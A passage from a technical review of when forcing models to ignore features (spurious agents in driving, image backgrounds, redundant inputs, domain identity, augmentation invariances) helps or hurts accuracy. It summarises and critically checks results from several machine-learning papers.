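Here $p_j$ is the vehicle's true position at time step $j$, $\hat{p}_j^{(i)}$ is its position on proposed path $i$, and $T$ is the number of time steps. Ghosal and colleagues deleted every spurious agent from the test scenes, so a model that had learned to rely on those agents should do worse.

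The standard model had an error of 0.817, and deleting agents at random during training barely changed this, giving 0.815. When the researchers added some annotated scenes to the training data and deleted only spurious agents from them, the error fell to 0.801. For ENP, they trained a small model on 20% of the annotated scenes to predict which agents were spurious, and it was right 84.9% of the time. They then used its predictions to delete spurious agents throughout the training data, which lowered the error to 0.774, about 5% below the standard model.

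The random-deletion control shows that training on emptier scenes doesn't explain ENP's gain. The added scenes could account for part of the gain over the standard model, but they are less likely to explain the difference between 0.801 and 0.774, because those two methods differed only in how many scenes they altered.

This experiment measures how much a model depends on irrelevant agents, but not what it loses by ignoring a useful one, because every model in the comparison could use the other agents. ENP also had nothing to select during the test, since the researchers had already deleted the spurious agents from the scenes. They don't report a separate result for crossings with a hidden pedestrian, the case that motivated the argument. They call the experiment preliminary, and the improvement is small enough that repeated training runs would be useful.

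### Birds that are hard to see

For the image experiment, Ghosal and colleagues altered Waterbirds so that each bird had a 5% chance of being hard to recognise. They cropped and heavily blurred these birds before pasting them onto the backgrounds. For a blurred bird, the background may be the best evidence available.

All the methods started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large set of ordinary photographs. ENP's first model learned to detect blurred birds. When the bird was clear, ENP added random noise to the background pixels so that the second model could not rely on them. Another version of ENP used the true contexts instead of predicted ones.

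| Method | Context information in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 67% |
| Group DRO | None | 60% |
| conDRO | All pictures | 73% |
| ENP with true contexts | All pictures | 73% |
| ENP | 10% of pictures | 72.8% |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary training here, though it had done so well on the original Waterbirds. A plausible reason is that its groups mixed clear and blurred birds, so failures on the rare blurred ones hardly affected the group averages. The published figures don't confirm this, because they give only one score per method and don't identify the worst group.

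Group DRO doesn't produce a strictly background-invariant model, so the 60% doesn't show how one would perform, even if the explanation is right. A more direct comparison would add noise to the background of every picture, including those with blurred birds.

The scoring also favours models that use the background when the bird is blurred. Dividing the pictures by bird, background and clarity gives eight groups, but Ghosal and colleagues left out the two in which a blurred bird has a mismatched background. They reasoned that nobody could identify the right label in those pictures. In the remaining groups, a blurred bird always has a matching background, so a model that followed the background in blurred pictures would label them all correctly. If the two missing groups were restored, the same model would get every picture in them wrong and have a worst-group accuracy of zero. Using this score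 therefore means assuming that the background stays reliable whenever the bird is unclear. This is reasonable if new pictures resemble the training set, where nearly all backgrounds match.

The results support giving a model information about the context, but they don't show that ENP is the best way to do it, because conDRO did just as well. The theoretical concern about conDRO is that it would overfit small groups, but the score leaves out the smallest ones, where overfitting would probably be worst. ENP's practical advantage was needing far fewer annotations. Its first model recognised 90% of contexts correctly with annotations on 0.5% of the training pictures, and 99.9% with annotations on 10%. However, ENP also used outlines separating the bird from the background, even for the test pictures, and a deployed system would have to produce those outlines itself.

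### Backgrounds in ordinary photographs

Long before these experiments, researchers knew that surroundings help to identify objects. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* (Torralba, 2003) described a model that uses simple visual statistics of a whole scene to predict which objects it is likely to contain, where they are and how large they appear. Later researchers cite the paper for the point that people rely on the background when an object is blurred or distorted.

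In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much image classifiers depend on backgrounds. They sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dogs, birds and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. For about 35% of the test photographs, a standard model classified the whole photograph correctly but failed when the same object was on a random background. The original background misled the model into a wrong answer in only about 3% of cases.

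These figures probably exaggerate how much more backgrounds help than harm. The 35% is probably too high because a random background can mislead the model and cutting out an object leaves rough edges. The same model's accuracy fell from 86.0% on natural photographs to 73.8% when the new background came from another picture of the same class, so much of the loss occurred even when the new background was appropriate.

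Xiao and colleagues also trained models on the altered pictures. One training set paired each object with a random background, which taught the model to rely little on backgrounds. This is close to the comparison missing from the bird experiment. A second set paired each object with a background from its own class, which shows how much of any change comes from the editing itself.

| Training pictures | Natural photographs | Objects on same-class backgrounds | Objects on random backgrounds |
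|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Objects on same-class backgrounds | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Objects on random backgrounds | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

On natural photographs, the model trained with random backgrounds was nearly 13 points less accurate than the standard model. Most of that gap seems to come from editing the pictures, because the model trained with same-class backgrounds also lost 11 points. Compared with the same-class model, the random-background model was about 2 points less accurate on natural photographs and 3 points less accurate on objects with same-class backgrounds. When the test backgrounds were random, the random-background model, which made little use of backgrounds, was 20 points more accurate.

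This is evidence for background invariance on ordinary photographs. It also shows that the 35% describes what one trained model depended on, since a model trained differently could do without most of that help. But Xiao and colleagues note that people can recognise the main object in most ImageNet photographs. The average loss of 2 points could include a much larger loss on the few photographs where the object is hard to see, and they don't report accuracy on those separately. The trade-off Ying and colleagues found with distorted objects is more direct evidence about objects that are hard to see.

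Current models still depend on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including recent ones trained on both images and text. Accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 points when they placed objects on plain or noisy backgrounds instead of natural ones. It was also 9 to 19 points lower when they pasted objects into completely unrelated scenes than into closely related ones. These losses show how much models with ordinary training rely on backgrounds, but not how well the same models would do after training to ignore them. Image editing may also have caused part of the drop on plain backgrounds, as it did in the earlier experiment.

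Fixing some errors on mismatched backgrounds doesn't seem to require removing the background. In one widely used model, Bersch and colleagues found cases where many small patches of the image matched the right object but the final answer was wrong. A simple correction that gave this local evidence more influence raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures they used to develop it. The effect of a mismatch also depended on the scene. As the object and background became less related, accuracy fell for most backgrounds, especially natural landscapes, but rose for a smaller number, more often scenes of human surroundings.

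## Can removal hurt when the feature adds no information?

In the driving and blurred-bird examples, ignoring a feature did harm because it held evidence missing from the rest of the input. Removing a feature can also raise a model's error when the rest of the input already determines the right answer. When labelled data are scarce, many solutions can fit the training data perfectly, and removing a redundant feature can change which one training produces. Forcing a representation to look the same in every environment can also do harm, because the representation must lose information about the label whenever label frequencies differ between environments.

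### A redundant feature and too few examples

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, analyse linear regression without noise. The core features are a list $z$ of $d$ numbers, and the label $y$ and the spurious feature $s$ are both fixed weighted sums of them:

$$y = \theta^{\star\top} z, \qquad s = \beta^{\star\top} z$$

Anyone who knows $z$ and the weights $\beta^\star$ can compute $s$, so $s$ adds no information. Earlier explanations for why removal reduces accuracy were that the core features were noisy or that removal damaged them. This setup rules out both.

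However, the learner has to estimate the weights from fewer training examples than there are core features, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, because earlier research had found that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards such solutions.

Their smallest example has two core features, with $\theta^\star = (2, 2)$ and $\beta^\star = (1, a)$. The only training example is $z = (1, 0)$, which gives $s = 1$ and $y = 2$ and contains no information about the second core feature. Without $s$, the smallest weights that fit are $(2, 0)$. With $s$, training can split the work evenly, giving a weight of 1 to the first core feature and a weight of 1 to $s$. The sum of squares is then 2 instead of 4. Substituting $s = z_1 + a z_2$ shows how this model treats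 new inputs:

$$\hat y = z_1 + s = 2 z_1 + a z_2$$

The model with $s$ effectively gives the second core feature a weight of $a$, although that feature was zero in training. The true weight is 2, so the squared error on a new input is $(2-a)^2 z_2^2$ with $s$ and $4 z_2^2$ without it. Removing $s$ therefore increases the error exactly when $a$ lies between 0 and 4. At $a = 2$, the model with $s$ predicts every input correctly, and removal introduces error. At $a = -2$, removal cuts the squared error to a quarter.

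Proposition 1 in the same paper generalises this to any number of features. Let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions in which the training inputs lie, so that $I - \Pi$ projects onto the directions training never covered. The weight on the spurious feature depends only on the covered parts of the two true weight lists, $\beta_{\text{cov}} = \Pi\beta^\star$ and $\theta_{\text{cov}} = \Pi\theta^\star$:

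$$\hat w = \frac{\beta_{\text{cov}} \cdot \theta_{\text{cov}}}{1 + \lVert \beta_{\text{cov}} \rVert^2}$$

In the uncovered directions, the model without $s$ has weights of zero, and the model with $s$ in effect has the weights $\hat w (I-\Pi)\beta^\star$. Write $u = (I-\Pi)\beta^\star$ and $v = (I-\Pi)\theta^\star$ for the uncovered parts of the two true weight lists, and $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[zz^\top]$ for how strongly the core features vary, separately and together, in the group of interest. Then

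$$\text{Error}_{\text{with } s} - \text{Error}_{\text{without } s} = \hat w^2\, u^\top \Sigma u - 2 \hat w\, u^\top \Sigma v$$

Removal hurts when this difference is negative. This happens only when the spurious feature and the label are related in the same direction (positively or negatively) in the uncovered part of the input as in the covered part, and $\hat w$ is less than twice the ideal weight for the uncovered part.

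Because $\Sigma$ differs between groups, removing $s$ can help one group and hurt another. For example, with three core features, $\theta^\star = (2,2,2)$, $\beta^\star = (1,2,-2)$ and the single training example $(1,0,0)$, the model without $s$ learns the weights $(2,0,0)$, while the model with $s$ behaves as if its weights were $(2,2,-2)$. Removal therefore hurts groups that vary mainly in the second feature, for which the model with $s$ had the right weight. It helps groups that vary mainly in the third, where it reduces the error in the weight from 4 to 2. If the second and third features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, removal lowers the error when the variance of the second is less than three times that of the third. Khani and Liang swap the two groups at one point in their discussion of this example and put the factor of 3 on the wrong variance, but the corrected result follows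 from their proposition.

### Why balanced data do not settle the matter

A common precaution is to balance the training data so that each label occurs equally often with each value of the spurious feature. Khani and Liang prove that balancing guarantees neither that removal is safe nor that it is harmful. For almost any list of labels and spurious values, they can construct a training set and two test sets with that same list, where removal raises the error on one test set and lowers it on the other. The exception is when the spurious feature is an exact multiple of the label, because removal then never helps.

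This example has four core features, with $\theta^\star = (1,0,1,0)$ and $\beta^\star = (1,1,-1,-1)$. The training inputs are $(1,0,0,0)$ with label 1 and $(0,1,0,0)$ with label 0. The spurious feature equals 1 for every input, in training and in both tests, so it is unrelated to the label.

| Test input | True label | Prediction with $s$ | Prediction without $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test A: $(0,2,1,0)$ | 1 | −1/3 | 0 |
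| Test A: $(0,2,0,1)$ | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Test B: $(0,-1,1,-3)$ | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Test B: $(-1,0,1,-3)$ | 0 | −1/3 | −1 |

On test A, which comes from Khani and Liang, removing the spurious feature lowers mean squared error from 0.94 to 0.50. On test B, which has the same labels and spurious values, removal raises the error from 0.11 to 1. The tests differ only in their core features, so the counts that a developer would normally balance are identical. A similar proof shows that removal can also hurt when the label and the spurious feature depend on entirely separate core features, even though removal seems harmless at first in that case.

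All of this assumes that $s$ keeps its relation to $z$ after deployment. The result is different if something can alter $s$ by itself, such as a faulty sensor or a person trying to fool the model. Khani and Liang define the robust error as the average error when $s$ takes its worst possible value for each input:

$$\text{RobustError}(M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{s'} \ell\big(y, M(z, s')\big)\Big]$$

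Their Proposition 2 shows that, by this measure, the model without $s$ is always better in the linear problem. For any input, some value of $s$ makes the two models give the same prediction, so the worst value of $s$ gives the model with $s$ an error at least as large as that of the model without it. In the two-feature example, changing $s$ from 1 to 3 on the training input moves the prediction from 2 to 4, while the right answer stays at 2. If the feature itself can be tampered with, the theory favours removing it, no matter how much ordinary accuracy falls.

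### What removal did on photographs, digits and comments

Khani and Liang tested the idea on three datasets, using only 500 or 1,000 labelled examples and averaging over 50 runs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a small neural network predicted whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether the person wore earrings. In Double-MNIST, the network received an image of two handwritten digits side by side and predicted the left one. The spurious feature was the right digit's label, which matched the left digit's about 90% of the time. In both cases the spurious feature was an extra input, so the network without it still received the full image.

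The third dataset contained Wikipedia comments that raters had marked as toxic or not. The spurious features were 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", and removing them meant replacing them with a neutral token. The last column of the table gives the results for self-training, a remedy that Khani and Liang propose.

| Dataset and group | Share of data | With the feature | Without it | Self-training |
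|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| Double-MNIST, all pairs | 100% | 92.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Same digit twice | 90% | 96.6% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Different digits | 10% | 53.4% | 64.1% | 56.7% |
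| Toxic comments, all | 100% | 90.1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |

Removal lowered average accuracy on all three datasets, by about half a point to one point. Groups for which the spurious feature had been a good guide lost the most. For example, accuracy fell by 11 points for people wearing both lipstick and earrings. But accuracy rose for the worst-off groups, by 26 points for people wearing only earrings and by 11 points for pairs of different digits. These experiments therefore support the claim that removal can reduce accuracy on average and for particular groups, but judged by worst-group accuracy, removal made both models more robust.

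The comments followed a similar pattern. Khani and Liang found that removal shrank the gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the 17 identity terms from 70.1 to 28.4 points on toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points on non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic ones and rising by 19 on non-toxic ones.

Tampering with the spurious feature reduced accuracy far more than removing it did. When Khani and Liang gave the feature its worst value for each example, the accuracy of the models that used it fell to 66.7% on CelebA, 47.3% on Double-MNIST and 74.9% on the comments. The models without the feature were unaffected.

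The comments are a poor test of the theory because some would be toxic about one identity but harmless about another, so deleting the identity term removes information about the label. Khani and Liang also found labels that seemed to reflect bias, such as a toxic label for the phrase "username is gay". Double-MNIST is a better test because the left digit alone determines the answer. There, the gap between the two models shrank as the training set grew, which fits the theory because more examples leave fewer directions uncovered. This harm from removal is therefore mainly a concern when labelled examples are few for the size of the model.

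### Keeping the predictions without the feature

Self-training uses the fact that some model without $s$ makes the same predictions as the model with it. In the two-feature example, that model has weights $(2, a)$ on the core features. One labelled example is not enough to find those weights, but unlabelled data can provide the remaining information.

The procedure first trains a model with $s$ on the labelled examples. That model predicts labels for a large set of unlabelled examples with known $z$ and $s$. A second model then trains on the real and predicted labels without access to $s$. If one unlabelled input is $z = (0,1)$ with $s = a$, the first model predicts $a$, and the second model can learn the weights $(2, a)$. Khani and Liang prove that with enough varied unlabelled inputs, the two models agree everywhere in the linear problem. Tampering with $s$ also doesn't affect the trained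 second model's predictions.

In theory, the method therefore copies the first model's mistakes along with what it got right. When $a = -2$, it would reproduce the wrong weight that removal had corrected. Self-training did better than this on CelebA, where it recovered 0.7 of the one point of average accuracy lost and kept almost all of the gain for the earrings-only group. On Double-MNIST, it restored the full average accuracy but lost most of the gain on pairs of different digits, as the theory suggests, so a developer who cares most about the worst group would still choose plain removal there. On the comments, it recovered about half of the loss.

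### Reliance that moves to another shortcut

Removing one spurious feature can increase a model's reliance on another. Khani and Liang illustrate this with $\theta^\star = (2,2,2)$ and two spurious features, $s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$. The single training example is again $(1,0,0)$, with label 2. With both spurious features, training gives a weight of 2/3 to each of $s_1$, $s_2$ and the core feature $z_1$. Removing $s_2$ raises the weight on $s_1$ to 1.

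| Spurious features available | Weight on $s_1$ | Effective weights on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2/3 | $(2, -2, -2)$ |
| Only $s_1$ | 1 | $(2, -3, 0)$ |
| Neither | none | $(2, 0, 0)$ |

The true weight of the second core feature is 2, so removing $s_2$ raises the error on that feature from 4 to 5, while the error on the third falls from 4 to 2. Removing both spurious features lowers both errors to 2, so the harm to groups that vary in the second core feature comes from removing only one spurious feature.

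Khani and Liang found a small effect of this kind on CelebA. They compared a model that received hair colour and earrings as extra inputs with one that received only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy on the earrings-only group fell from 37.0% to 33.3%, and tampering with the earrings input reduced accuracy by 16.8 points instead of 15.4. The published table labels the attributes inconsistently, but its figures for the second model match those for the earrings model elsewhere in the paper.

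*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found much larger shifts. Each picture in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car in front of a background with another object beside it, and the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. In training, the background and the object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each match the type of car 95% of the time. Neither matches in only 0.25% of training pictures. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls from its level on pictures distributed like the training set.

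| Method | Shortcuts labelled in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With labels for only the background, Group DRO nearly eliminated the accuracy loss from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. Labels for only the object had the reverse effect. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three other methods that use such labels. In all of these cases, accuracy still improved on pictures where both cues misled. Those pictures were usually the hardest, so a developer who tracked only worst-group accuracy would see an improvement and could miss the new weakness.

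Methods that guess which shortcuts are present have a related problem, because the guess can depend on how long a model has been trained. After one pass through the training data, ERM's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. A second pass weakened the link with the background and strengthened the one with the object. Environment inference for invariant learning uses a briefly trained ERM model to work out which groups to correct for. When that model was trained for one pass, the method reduced the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 24.7. With two passes, the background loss was 21.5 points and the object loss was 6.8.

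Li and colleagues also looked for the effect on ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test pictures raised a standard model's accuracy on cartons by 30 points. For models trained on altered textures or altered backgrounds, the gain was 36 points. That six-point difference is only three pictures, because ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class. Across all classes, the watermark lowered these models' accuracy by about as much as it lowered the standard model's. Altering the textures also made the watermark more conspicuous, which is a different cause from the competition between shortcuts in the linear example.

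### An exact condition

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to later research. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) supplies one for linear classifiers. Suppose the core feature and every shortcut each predict all the training labels perfectly. The classifier with the widest margin between the two classes still uses all of them, and weights each feature in proportion to its size in the input. Each feature therefore contributes to the total score in proportion to its size squared. Helpful features add to the score, misleading ones subtract from it, and the answer is right when the total is positive.

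Let the core feature have size 5, the background 6 and the object 4. Removing a shortcut here means randomising it in every training example, so its weight becomes zero.

| Test pictures | Nothing removed | Object removed | Background removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only background misleads | 25 − 36 + 16 = 5 | 25 − 36 = −11 | 25 + 16 = 41 |
| Only object misleads | 25 + 36 − 16 = 45 | 25 + 36 = 61 | 25 − 16 = 9 |
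| Both mislead | 25 − 36 − 16 = −27 | 25 − 36 = −11 | 25 − 16 = 9 |

With nothing removed, the classifier gets pictures with a misleading background right, because the object and the car together outweigh the background. Once the object is gone, the background wins. In general, removing a shortcut of size $b$ turns a correct group into an incorrect one exactly when the shortcut was helping that group and the group's score $M$ satisfied

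$$0 < M \le b^2$$

Removing more shortcuts can only raise the lowest score in each column, so worst-group accuracy never falls in this model. Removing only the background is enough for the model to classify every group correctly, because the core feature then outweighs the remaining shortcuts. The same rule holds for logistic regression on unlimited noisy data, with each feature's squared size replaced by the log-odds of its reliability.

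Alavi discloses that AI tools helped to draft the proofs, but simulations and tests on deep networks agreed closely with them. In one network test, Alavi added a second shortcut to Waterbirds, a watermark that matched the label 90% of the time. Replacing backgrounds during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with backgrounds replaced, to 85.8% with the watermark randomised, and to 98.2% with both.

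A harder test used pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, each of which influenced the network's predictions more than the animal did. When a shortcut that had been helping a group was removed while another still misled it, that group's accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. The theory was wrong in one respect. It predicts no change for groups in which every misleading shortcut has already been removed, but their accuracy fell by 8.5 points, mostly when the last shortcut was removed. The drop came from pictures in which the network had misread the animal but the remaining shortcuts had led it to the right answer. Because the core feature was weak here, removing the shortcuts took away useful evidence, as described earlier for driving.

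Removal can also introduce errors, as when software that replaces a background accidentally changes the bird but keeps the old label. Alavi simulated this by pasting in a bird of the other class in 5% of the edited pictures. With the watermark still available as a shortcut, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the faulty edits made the bird a less reliable guide to the label than the watermark. Removing both the background and watermark shortcuts made training more tolerant of such errors.

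It is unclear how far these results extend to shortcuts that nobody has identified. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that standard tests check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, so they can miss a switch to an unknown one. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce several shortcuts at once in transformers, leaves open how those shortcuts affect one another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) leaves the same question open for language models that learn from examples in a prompt.

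### When label frequencies differ

The other mechanism can occur even when data is plentiful. It affects methods that make the representation's distribution the same in every environment, such as the adversarial training that Ganin and colleagues introduced. These methods remove the identity of the environment, which can be entirely redundant for predicting the label.

Suppose that cows make up half of the animals photographed in one country and 90% in another, and that every photograph clearly shows whether the animal is a cow. Knowing the country then doesn't help identify cows. But a representation that identifies cows perfectly also contains some information about the country, because cows are more common in the second. A representation with no information about the country therefore cannot identify cows perfectly in both countries.

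Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a lower bound on error. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the model's error in the environment that supplies the labelled training data and $\varepsilon_T$ its error in the environment where it will be used. The bound compares distributions by their Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{\text{JS}}$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the labels $Y$ are at least as far apart in the two environments as the representations $Z$, then

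$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\Big)^2$$

The proof rests on two facts. Since the model computes its predictions from the representation, the predictions cannot differ more between environments than the representations do. And within one environment, the distance between the distribution of predictions and the distribution of labels is at most the square root of the error. Going from the labels in one environment to the labels in the other by way of the two sets of predictions gives

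$$d_{\text{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) \ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon_S} + d_{\text{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_T}$$

and the bound follows by rearranging. It applies to any method, however much data it has.

The distance between the two countries' label distributions is about 0.38, so with a perfectly invariant representation the two errors must add up to at least 0.073. Counting directly gives a much stronger bound. An invariant representation makes the model predict "cow" equally often in both countries. If it predicts "cow" for a share $q$ of the photographs, its error is at least $|q - 0.5|$ in the first country and $|q - 0.9|$ in the second, and these add up to at least 0.40 for every $q$. A model that is perfect in the first country is therefore wrong on at least 40% of photographs from the second, and the lowest achievable worst-case error is 20%, with the same error in both countries. Without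 the invariance requirement, the error could be zero in both.

Real methods usually achieve only approximate invariance, which weakens the bound. Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect by applying the method of Ganin and colleagues to three digit datasets with different label frequencies. Accuracy in the new environment rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in other ways, so the main experiment doesn't show that label frequencies caused the decline.

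Equal label frequencies don't guarantee success either. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −0.5. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is perfect in both environments. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes the environments look identical, and half the labels are 1 in each. But label 1 now occupies the upper half in the training environment and the lower half in the new one. Any rule that is right about a point in one environment is wrong about it in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

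The lower bound is zero in this example. *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that the bound is uninformative whenever label frequencies match. It also shows that an attacker can push unsupervised domain adaptation methods towards harmful representations by tampering with the training data.

Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound that shows when matching distributions is enough. Error in the new environment is at most the sum of the training error, the distance between the two input distributions, and a term for how much the correct labelling rules differ. Forcing the distributions together reduces the distance between them, but in the shifted-interval example it makes the labelling term as large as it can be.

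*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) instead matches the representations separately within each label. The representations of cows then have to match across the two countries, as do those of other animals, but the share of cows may differ. This avoids the conflict in the cow example and would rule out the shifted intervals. It is harder to apply because the new environment usually has no labels, so the method has to estimate them.

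## What if an invariance is right for some inputs only?

Developers also train models to ignore changes to a whole input, such as rotating a picture, cropping it or shifting its colours. They usually apply the same kind of change to every training example, although it may preserve the right answer for only some of them. Changing a chair's colour doesn't stop it being a chair, but changing a flower's colour can make it look like another species. Turning an 8 upside down leaves it an 8, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

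The digits show how large the loss can be. Suppose the ten digits are equally common, every 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and a model gives the same output for a picture and its upside-down copy. Whenever it gets a 6 right, it gets the matching 9 wrong, so its accuracies on the two digits add up to at most 100%, and at least one of them is no higher than 50%. Its average accuracy over all ten digits cannot exceed 90%, even if it recognises the other eight perfectly. Rotating the digits only slightly would avoid the problem. A safe amount is harder to choose for photographs because it differs from class to class.

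### Classes that lose accuracy while the average rises

Random cropping, the most common augmentation for photographs, cuts out a random part of the picture, enlarges it and keeps the original label. By default, the part can be as small as 8% of the picture. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained networks on ImageNet with crops of different minimum sizes. Strong cropping raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, but lowered its accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46% and on academic gowns from 62% to 40%.

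The harm also carried over to another task. A network reused to classify plants and animals in the iNaturalist dataset was 70% accurate on one class if its original training left out cropping and 30% accurate if it included cropping.

These are extreme cases. In a statistical test at 95% confidence, cropping did not raise accuracy for 4.5% of the ImageNet classes with ResNet-50, 1.0% with a vision transformer and 0.1% with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network.

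Balestriero and colleagues tested how much cropping each class tolerates by showing cropped images to six trained networks. On average, accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the image remained. For some classes 8% was enough, while for others accuracy began to fall at around 50%. The pattern was the same across all six networks and in tests that changed colours or blanked out part of the image.

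Write $T_\alpha$ for a change of strength $\alpha$ and $f^*$ for the correct labelling. The change is safe for an input $x$ only if

$$f^*(T_\alpha(x)) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every strength } \alpha \text{ used in training}$$

If altering a training picture changes its correct label, a model that still fits all the altered pictures with their old labels has learned the wrong label for that altered picture.

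Such losses may have causes other than a wrong invariance. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and does not target any particular change to the picture, also affected classes unequally. It did not raise accuracy for 30.3% of classes with ResNet-50 in the same statistical test.

Faulty labels explain much of the rest. Many ImageNet pictures show several objects or fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one answer. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with newer labels that allow any plausible answer. The 50 worst-hit classes lost about 5 points of accuracy with the original labels and about 1 point with the new ones. For barn spiders, the strongest cropping gave the highest accuracy under the new labels. Some real losses remained, with 37 classes losing more than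 4 points but none losing more than 11.

Kirichenko and colleagues traced these losses to classes that augmentation makes harder to tell apart. A crop of a car photo may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the model learns to label wheels as cars. Among the most affected non-animal classes, about 53% of the confusions were between similar objects, such as frying pans and woks. Another 10% were between unrelated objects, such as bath towels and pillows.

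Colour changes often affected classes that differ in colour or texture, as the flower example would suggest. They raised average accuracy by only 0.1 points and lowered accuracy for a significant number of classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues tested flower photographs, they used cropping instead, which raised the average by 2 points but lowered accuracy for some species.

### Adjusting the invariance to the class

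When Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the classes that suffer from it, those classes still lost accuracy as the cropping of the other classes became stronger. The car example shows why. Crops of cars teach the model to call wheels cars, so leaving the wheel pictures uncropped does not remove the mistake.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore adjusted the classes that the network had begun to predict wrongly more often. For each such class $l$, they chose the minimum crop size $s$ that gave the fewest mistakes in total:

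$$s_l^* = \arg\min_s \big[\text{FP}_l(s) + \text{FN}_l(s)\big]$$

Here $\text{FP}_l$ counts pictures of other classes that the network labels $l$, and $\text{FN}_l$ counts pictures of $l$ that it labels as something else. The second count matters because a class with too little cropping becomes harder to recognise.

| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
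| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that cropping hurts | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted for 50 classes predicted wrongly more often | 76.7% | 56.3% |

On the worst-hit classes, the last policy closed a little under half of the gap between strong and mild cropping, while average accuracy fell by 0.1 points. The true gain may be smaller, because Kirichenko and colleagues used the same validation pictures to choose and score the policy. The obvious remedy, in the third row, did 11 points worse on these classes than leaving the cropping alone. So a selective policy can do more harm than a uniform one if it selects the wrong classes.

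Choosing an augmentation strength for each class may still be too coarse, because one crop of a car image can contain most of the car while another shows only a wheel, which makes it a bad example of the class. Kirichenko and colleagues list several methods that learn augmentations from the training data, including Augerino and methods that learn a separate policy for each class or input. The learned policy depends on the method's objective, and Balestriero and colleagues warn that a policy learned to maximise average accuracy can sacrifice a few classes completely, as a hand-picked policy can.

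Some later methods target differences between classes directly. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) studies augmentation that blends training examples, and proposes a way to find the technique with the least class bias. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measures how much augmentation widens the range of accuracies across classes, and reports that its method reduces this widening. A narrower range is encouraging, but it can also result from lower accuracy on the best classes.

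All of these experiments used models from before 2025. The harm from cropping varied widely between the architectures that Balestriero and colleagues tested, so the ResNet-50 figures are a poor guide to how much cropping harms models from 2025 and 2026.

### Changes that a model should notice

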